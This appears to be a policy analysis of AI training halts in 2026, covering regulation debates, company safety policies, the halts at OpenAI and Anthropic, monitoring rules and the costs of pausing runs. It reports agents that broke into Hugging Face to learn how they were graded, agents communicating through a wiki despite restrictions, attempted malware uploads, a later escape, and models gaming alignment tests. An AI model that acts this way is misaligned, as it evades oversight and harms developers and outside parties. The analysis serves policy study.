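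Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the argument to advanced AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how fast society changes will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change. They want a "broad portfolio of defenses," in which resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "must become central." They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Halting one company's training run protects people from only one model, while repairing a hospital's software protects it from many, including stolen and foreign ones.

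Kapoor and colleagues argue that some of the AI industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives by treating the technology as all-powerful. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing it down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, such as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This is an argument against relying mainly on halts, but it allows for some. A slowdown could, for instance, give hospitals the time they need to repair their software.

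### Release is easier to see

A release has a date, a named product and customers, and outsiders can test the product. Internal systems have none of these features, so companies and regulators can tell more easily when a duty applies if it begins at release. EU and Chinese law already take a similar approach by exempting some research before a product reaches the market.

The American government showed that it could act on a released model in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the government had to use export control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. If a law written for another purpose can stop a commercial service within hours, a dedicated release law should work at least as well for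 closed-weight models. For open-weight models, a regulator would have to act before release.

What officials can see also depends on the rules. In the same month, President Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, so officials may learn about a model only when customers do. A duty to report training runs would make development more visible too. Release is easier to see partly because of what governments have chosen to ask companies to report.

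### The value of free research

Halting research delays its benefits. Amodei (2026) makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although he wants AI development to slow down. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. A rule that applied only to release would let a company keep using an unreleased model to search for drugs.

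Research also produces knowledge that makes AI safer. Amodei thinks the proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying those models for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A long halt in 2023 would have delayed the models that researchers needed to study.

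But Amodei draws the opposite conclusion for 2026, because he thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The case for free research therefore weakens as models become worth studying. It is also weaker for experiments that can affect outsiders. Researchers who are free to study a dangerous virus are not free to let it out of the laboratory, and an AI agent connected to the internet raises a similar problem.

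### Judging an unfinished model

A regulator can test a finished model before deciding on its release, but to block a training run, it has to predict what the run will produce. The evidence for such predictions is poor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

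*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of a loss of control only weakly plausible. An official who ordered a halt on such evidence would be choosing between forecasts. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has already made progress drastically faster since the summer. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

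This argument favors release rules less than it first appears to, because a finished model can also game its tests, and so the weaknesses Cotra describes affect release decisions too. She wants better and more open evidence, which is compatible with oversight at either stage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* also concludes that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone. And some halts, such as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in, require no forecast because they respond to something that has already happened. The difficulty of forecasting is therefore a much stronger objection to blocking a run before it starts than to pausing one after an incident.

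### The American lead over China

A halt in one country may help its rivals. When a reporter asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins," according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but did not want to lose "our edge in the global competition."

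David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. The AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months. By either estimate, a year without American progress would probably give China the lead if Chinese companies could keep up their pace without American models to learn from. A release rule uses up less of the lead because a company can keep improving a model it is not yet allowed to sell, although it loses the revenue.

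By the same figures, the United States could halt briefly and keep most of its lead. Even if OpenAI's two-week pause had stopped all American progress, which it did not, it would have used up between 5 and 8 percent of the lead that Sacks described. Amodei likewise argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and notes that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose. Competition is therefore a strong objection to a long national pause, but only a weak one to a brief halt to repair a known fault.

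The value of a lead over China also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it will last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Rivalry does not rule out cooperation, either. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

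### Voluntary halts and liability

Several opponents of halt laws do not object when companies choose to halt. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Sacks wrote that he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he added. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, likewise said on television that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without the government forcing it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

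Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem that companies can manage with good enough test environments (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). He said that a company that cannot show a product is safe can simply not release it. Nvidia sells the chips that AI development requires, so Huang has a commercial interest in continued development. His argument also depends on test environments containing the models, which several failed to do in 2026.

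A company that halts by choice can still lose ground to competitors that continue. Sacks would answer that companies already have reason to be careful, since a company faces "massive product-liability exposure" if its products enable a damaging cyberattack. Liability lets companies do research freely and makes them pay for any harm that results. Amodei wants to keep liability but considers it insufficient without regulation. The threat of a lawsuit is least useful against the harms that halts are mainly meant to prevent, because no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

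### Amodei's mixed position

Both sides can quote Amodei. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. In November he called a general pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. These reasons explain why he thinks a pause is undesirable better than why it would be infeasible.

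Yet Amodei also wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely," and he would let the government block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. Amodei can support these measures and still oppose a general pause, because a government can stop one dangerous run while other development continues. His arguments against a general pause therefore do not apply to a narrow halt, and he is not among those who would regulate only release.

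### Answering the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most awkward fact for this view, because the agents responsible were still being evaluated. Hundreds of them reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Some other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

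They still see the incidents mainly as a security failure. They think known methods of AI control, which limit what an agent can do, would have prevented the break-in. They recommend investing in better methods, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing companies so that staff use them. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do. To control the pace of frontier AI development, they would prefer to set standards for how AI companies are run. Such standards would constrain development and could lead to a limited duty to stop, because a company that cannot contain its agents has little choice but to stop running them.

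Existing law can also apply to harm done before a model is released. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general into the break-in. It warns that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from the managers who decided how to run them. These inquiries show that companies can be held accountable for their research even if regulators have no power to halt it, but they begin after the harm is done.

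The strongest evidence against regulating only release would be serious harm from a model that its developer had never released. The break-in at Hugging Face did not cause such harm. Amodei himself says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Kapoor and Narayanan take the incidents as support for their continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. On this reasoning, society gets warnings and has time to respond.

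The hypothesis would fail if a disaster came without such warnings, or if known control methods were in place and did not prevent it. Warnings also help little if companies do not act on them effectively. The September escape at OpenAI came after the company had introduced its monitoring rule. Some relevant evidence may also be hard to recognize, because investigators might have to trace harm from a released model back to an internal model that had corrupted its training.

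## Company rules on halting and the halts of 2026

AI companies began publishing rules about when they would stop development in September 2023, almost three years before OpenAI first paused training over safety. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, although twenty had pledged to. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Magic and G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver set conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere set no conditions for halting either.

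Under most of these policies, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. When a model has one of these capabilities, the company has to add safeguards, and if it can't add them in time, it has to stop. The company may therefore continue with a dangerous model as long as it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

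### What triggers a halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs strong safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans," so the rule covers even a model that is never released. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

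Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But the wording METR quotes requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so OpenAI has to pause only if it judges its own safeguards insufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change adds little to the overall risk.

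Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Automated research and misalignment can cause harm inside a company even if it never sells the model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical capability levels for automated research.

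Meta's rule had the most direct wording in METR's comparison. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would "stop development." But the policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that quietly sabotaged Meta's research would not have triggered it. The threshold also depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta could have argued that a model no more dangerous than its competitors' did not qualify.

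All twelve policies describe some kind of oversight, but the companies themselves decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its policy's change log that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

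When the evidence is unclear, whether a company halts depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI tightened controls on its Astra model in August as soon as it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. Anthropic relied on its best judgment that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, though it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. OpenAI's approach will produce more halts, including some that prove unnecessary.

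### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

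Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. A model reaches the policy's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic plans to respond by logging and analyzing all critical development work, running ambitious security projects, testing its models' alignment and publishing risk reports that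 at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use them to cause one. The controls would have to bind the chief executive too. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone, so its unconditional plans contain no duty to halt.

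An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would follow the industry recommendations if it were confident that the other relevant developers were doing so. If it had a lead, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead was gone. The second commitment applies when halting would harm Anthropic least. But Anthropic judges how far ahead it is, and a lead of a few weeks would justify only a short delay.

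The earlier promise was weaker than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that the policy could always be revised, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic had also loosened a rule after failing to meet it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. The lapse was minor, but a company can change a threshold in the same way, perhaps when much more money is at stake.

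In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, and it made such a pause in November.

### OpenAI's halt

OpenAI described its halt in three posts. It published OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, an account of its new safeguards on August 18 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1. Together with press reports, they give the following sequence:

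| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Disclosed that its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face during a test |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold |
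| August 28 | Restarted the large RL run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs |

Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers took about a week to discover it, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* for a Chinese financial news site. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. It had not applied them to this test because it had underestimated the system.

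OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. The company had therefore protected its research environment less well than its commercial service, much as Kwon and Casper had described. It also suspended some model use in its research clusters immediately after the break-in.

The cause of the two-week pause is less clear. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the break-in to harden its systems. But Fortune reported that when OpenAI announced the pause in August, it told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also denied that any single event was decisive. He said capabilities had grown faster than researchers expected and that they had seen varying degrees of misalignment.

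The dates suggest that the framework did not require the training pause when it began. According to 杨, Altman said around August 18 that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for more than two weeks. If so, the pause began before August 7, when OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical. The framework's rule for Critical models applies more clearly to the Astra work that OpenAI paused on August 7. But Pachocki said some of the new protections went further than the framework, which OpenAI intended to revise.

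OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, while many other Astra jobs waited. On August 18 Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was still far from back to normal, and executives would not estimate how long the delays would last. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large RL run, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI had called this run "planned" in August but wrote in September of restarting it, so some of the training may have happened before the hold.

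In August OpenAI had said that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, without saying how much would be enough. The September post reported some evidence from a test that OpenAI had built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in. The test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. The result is relevant because it concerns the same kind of behavior as the break-in, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

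By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had already restarted the run and was preparing to release the model. This was consistent with the framework, which requires sufficient safeguards and sets no minimum length for a halt. However, the new requirements did not prevent the September escape, after which the company paused again.

Outsiders knew about the August halt mainly because OpenAI told them. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test Astra's capabilities. Those testers could find out how dangerous Astra was, but they could not learn from testing one model whether OpenAI had stopped a training run elsewhere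 on its chips.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most specific rule on halting comes from the post of August 18, not from the version of the Preparedness Framework that applied that month. The rule concerns suspicious activity during training, testing and other use of models.

OpenAI's detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's available reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

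If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is long enough for a capable agent to do considerable damage, but much shorter than the week OpenAI took to discover the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule also makes a pause the default when any doubt remains, so staff do not have to prove the model is dangerous, which could be difficult in half an hour.

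OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies widely between jobs. If a training run used 10,000 chips for inference, monitoring it would take roughly 2,000 more. OpenAI needs this extra computing power even if it never has to pause anything. A company short of chips would therefore have a reason to monitor fewer jobs, and the 30-minute rule would then apply to less of its work.

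OpenAI planned a faster response for its customers. If the monitor flags a task run through OpenAI's API, the task stops. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A false alarm in a large training run would idle far more chips, which is a plausible reason for asking people to check the alarm first.

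OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule in a post, so it could weaken the rule without amending its framework. It has said it will revise the framework to bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment.

### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic concluded that its alignment and security were not good enough for its next generation of models. On November 30, Amodei announced that the next model's pretraining would be delayed by at least six weeks, until January.

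He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the delay among several voluntary steps, along with the 14-day waiting period.

Rojas reported that Amodei expected continuing smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay alone postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

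Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, RL and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. The reassignment could matter more than the new start date. If these employees had spent the six weeks preparing the run instead, Anthropic would have started it with better methods and could have made up much of the delay.

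Anthropic's written policy required none of this. Amodei called the company's actions voluntary and hoped to formalize them over time. The delay is also somewhat at odds with the policy's argument against pausing alone. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic made it without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The policy's argument is more convincing against a long or open-ended pause, during which a company could lose its place among the leaders.

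Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and Ortutay reported that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and a longer delay might worry shareholders more. But the reaction gives companies little reason to assume that a short halt will immediately lower their share price.

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. He did not tie the restart to a particular test result or an outside reviewer's approval, so Anthropic set the standard for resuming and will also judge whether it has met that standard.

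### How outsiders could check a halt

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether anyone could tell the delay apart from Anthropic's normal schedule, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use its chips for post-training. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake.

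That is plausible, because many employees would know what the chips were doing. Anthropic has also expanded the channels staff can use to report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the policy did not require the delay, so faking it might not count as a breach.

To verify the delay, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic originally planned to begin pretraining and what it did with the chips instead. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, have the best chance of finding out. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to accept them. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

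With Anthropic's cooperation, METR researchers reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reported. Evaluators with similar access could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had started, since such a run occupies many chips for weeks. They would find it harder to establish what the company would have done without the delay, because plans change for many reasons.

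Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has had the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. But the reports cover the dangers of Anthropic's models and the strength of its safeguards, so a reviewer could find a report's reasoning sound without checking whether any particular training run had stopped.

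### Limits based on measurements

A halt would be easier to check if companies agreed in advance on what would start and end it. In November Pachocki proposed common limits based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which reflects how poorly a base model predicts text and falls as models improve. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures.

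Kaplan warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before RL, so a limit based on loss alone would not have covered the RL runs that OpenAI halted in August. The milestones for resuming would also be hard to define, because there is no measure as precise as loss for whether a company's staff understand the model well enough to continue.

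## What it costs to pause and restart a training run

A company that pauses a training run may lose some recent work, and restarting the run later takes minutes. Engineers know a lot about both problems because hardware faults often stop large runs. During the pause, the company pays for any chips that sit idle, and its next model is delayed. If the halt lasts weeks, most of the loss comes from this wait.

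### What a checkpoint holds

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining checkpoints at Meta that contain the model's weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in its training data. The optimizer is the software that adjusts the weights, and its state is a record of recent adjustments that it uses in calculating the next ones. The saved position lets the run continue without skipping or repeating data.

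Training checkpoints can be large. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights, whose full pretraining checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes. The company saved one every 250 steps, or updates of the weights. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone would need about 1 terabyte, so most of the file is presumably optimizer state. A thief could run the model without that part, but the developer needs it to continue training smoothly.

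In RL, copies of the model may be partway through long tasks when the run stops. Reflection AI saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps of its largest RL run. Frequent saving makes sense in RL because a step can last minutes or even hours, while a pretraining step takes seconds, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*. They report that a save delays training by at most about five seconds.

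Even a recent checkpoint may leave out the unfinished attempts. When machines failed during an attempt, Reflection AI restarted it from the original prompt. The system that trained DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model avoids this loss of progress (DeepSeek, 2026). It can stop the model after any token and stores the model's working memory as the text grows, so an interrupted attempt continues exactly where it stopped. It can also suspend the software environment an agent is working in.

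DeepSeek built this mechanism for pausing and resuming task attempts to make RL faster. Training and task attempts take turns on the same chips, so unfinished attempts have to stop at every switch. The mechanism also lets a job give up its chips to other work without losing progress, and a developer could use it to halt a run. But a developer that halts because an agent is attacking another company's systems will not want to resume that attempt, so it would have to discard the attempt and lose the work.

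### Restarting a run

Restarting a large run takes roughly five steps:

1. Scheduling software assigns machines to the job.
2. The machines start the training software and check their hardware.
3. The chips reconnect to one another.
4. Each chip loads its part of the checkpoint.
5. The run completes a slow first step, in which it compiles code and loads the next batches of data.

Salpekar and colleagues timed these steps on up to 98,000 GPUs, the chips most developers use to train their models. Assigning machines could take five minutes if the job had released its old ones, and much less if it had kept them and had spares ready. Reconnecting the machines took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

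After an accidental stop, engineers also have to notice the failure and find its cause, a delay that a planned pause avoids. According to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), standard communication software waits ten minutes by default before it times out on a chip that has stopped responding.

A restarted run may also be slow at first. During Reflection AI's pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs, the median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 50 minutes to reach 95 percent of normal speed. The company therefore counts a typical restart as losing about an hour. That overstates the lost work, because the run was still making progress, though more slowly, for most of that hour.

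Developers also often stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 deliberate restarts over three months, which engineers made to change code or data. These were 17 percent of all incidents the company recorded in its training jobs. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, a job that kept its machines resumed in about a minute, while one that released them needed 8 to 13 minutes. A company that pauses for two weeks will probably have given the machines to other work, so the longer time is the better estimate of how long a restart takes after a halt.

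### Orderly and abrupt stops

In an orderly stop, the run finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and shuts down, losing almost no work. An abrupt stop can come at any time between checkpoints, and the run loses all work since the last one. Zhao and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints, so an abrupt stop would lose about 15 minutes of training on average and 30 at worst. ByteDance's system can save at every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent, so an abrupt stop would lose little more work than an orderly one.

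An emergency halt therefore doesn't have to wait for a save. If staff fear that a model is breaking out of its test environment, they can cut the power immediately, and the company will usually lose less than half an hour of pretraining. In RL it may also lose the unfinished attempts.

The loss is much larger when the fault is older than the last checkpoint. If a developer discovers that someone corrupted the training data a week ago, it may have to go back to a checkpoint from before then, if it kept one, and repeat a week of training.

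Saving more often reduces the work lost in an abrupt stop, but each save can hold up training. Let *C* be the time that a save holds up training, *T* the interval between saves and *M* the average time between failures. Saving then uses up a share of about *C*/*T* of the run's time. Repeating lost work uses up about *T*/(2*M*), since each failure costs half an interval. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives a formula that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974:

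*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

If each save holds up training for 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 13 minutes. If failures come every 18 minutes, it falls to about 4 minutes. The formula is an approximation that works when saves are short compared with the time between failures. Planned halts don't change the best interval, because the developer can save just before them.

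### How often large runs stop anyway

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. They compare runs by effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress. Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs, failures are more frequent and each recovery takes longer, up to 10 minutes. If every GPU has to wait for a 10-minute recovery, only 8 of every 18 minutes remain for training, or 44 percent.

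Meta's solution was to divide the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue after a short stall. With a stall of three minutes, the run trains at full strength for 8 minutes out of 18 and at eleven-twelfths strength for 7, which raises effective training time to 80 percent. (The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, evidently a slip, because only 11/12 gives 80 percent.)

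The engineers calculated both percentages from short tests rather than measuring them over a full run. In their one full-scale test of the new method, the run stalled for about three minutes when they shut down a group and for about 100 seconds when the group rejoined, a total of nearly five minutes. Two software fixes would cut that to about three minutes if they work as expected, but the engineers had not yet tested them at that scale.

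This method helps less with a halt than with an accident, because a halt has to stop all 12 groups. The 10-minute recovery is therefore the better estimate for restarting after a halt. The method could also make a run harder to halt from outside, because the software is designed to continue without any group that drops out. Meta spread the groups over four buildings, so an official who had one building switched off might slow such a run without stopping it.

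Smaller runs can lose very little time. Wan and colleagues report effective training time of up to 97 percent for a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs. But the loss also depends on the company's engineering. Reflection AI used fewer GPUs and recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days, but its effective training time, measured comparably, was 77 percent. It rose to 92 percent in the last fifth of the run, after the company had fixed several problems. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool for comparing cloud providers, estimates that a cluster of about 5,000 GPUs loses 14 percent of its computing to failures and spare machines with a top provider, and 28 percent with a weaker one.

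These figures suggest that a single pause is unlikely to ruin a training run. A run that fails every 18 minutes stops 80 times a day by accident, so one more stop would hardly matter. A developer with poor recovery software would lose more time from each stop, but still closer to hours than weeks.

### The price of idle chips

The direct cost of a halt is the number of GPUs, times the hours they sit idle, times the hourly price of a GPU. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a 10-minute restart of 100,000 GPUs costs about $33,000, and leaving them idle for two weeks costs about $67 million.

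Two dollars is plausible for a large customer with a long contract. In SemiAnalysis' example of a 36-month contract for 4,096 GPUs, the GPU charges come to $1.84 to $2.18 per GPU per hour. But open-market prices were higher in 2026. In mid-October, an index of transactions at specialized AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the GPU in Meta's study, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the cloud company Nebius' prices from October for GPUs without a long contract, including the newer B200.

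| Price per GPU-hour | What the price is for | 10-minute restart of 100,000 GPUs | Two idle weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Assumed price | $33,000 | $67 million |
| $2.74 | H100, actual transactions (EconoTimes) | $46,000 | $92 million |
| $3.53 | H100, median advertised price (EconoTimes) | $59,000 | $119 million |
| $4.50 | H100 at Nebius (TMTPost) | $75,000 | $151 million |
| $8.50 | B200 at Nebius (TMTPost) | $142,000 | $286 million |

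The transaction price is the best estimate because customers paid it. At that price, the restart costs about $46,000 and the two weeks cost about $92 million. Even this price is unstable. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the H100's rental price on another index rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 in early September. The B200 figures exaggerate the difference between the two chips, since a developer would need fewer B200s to do the same work.

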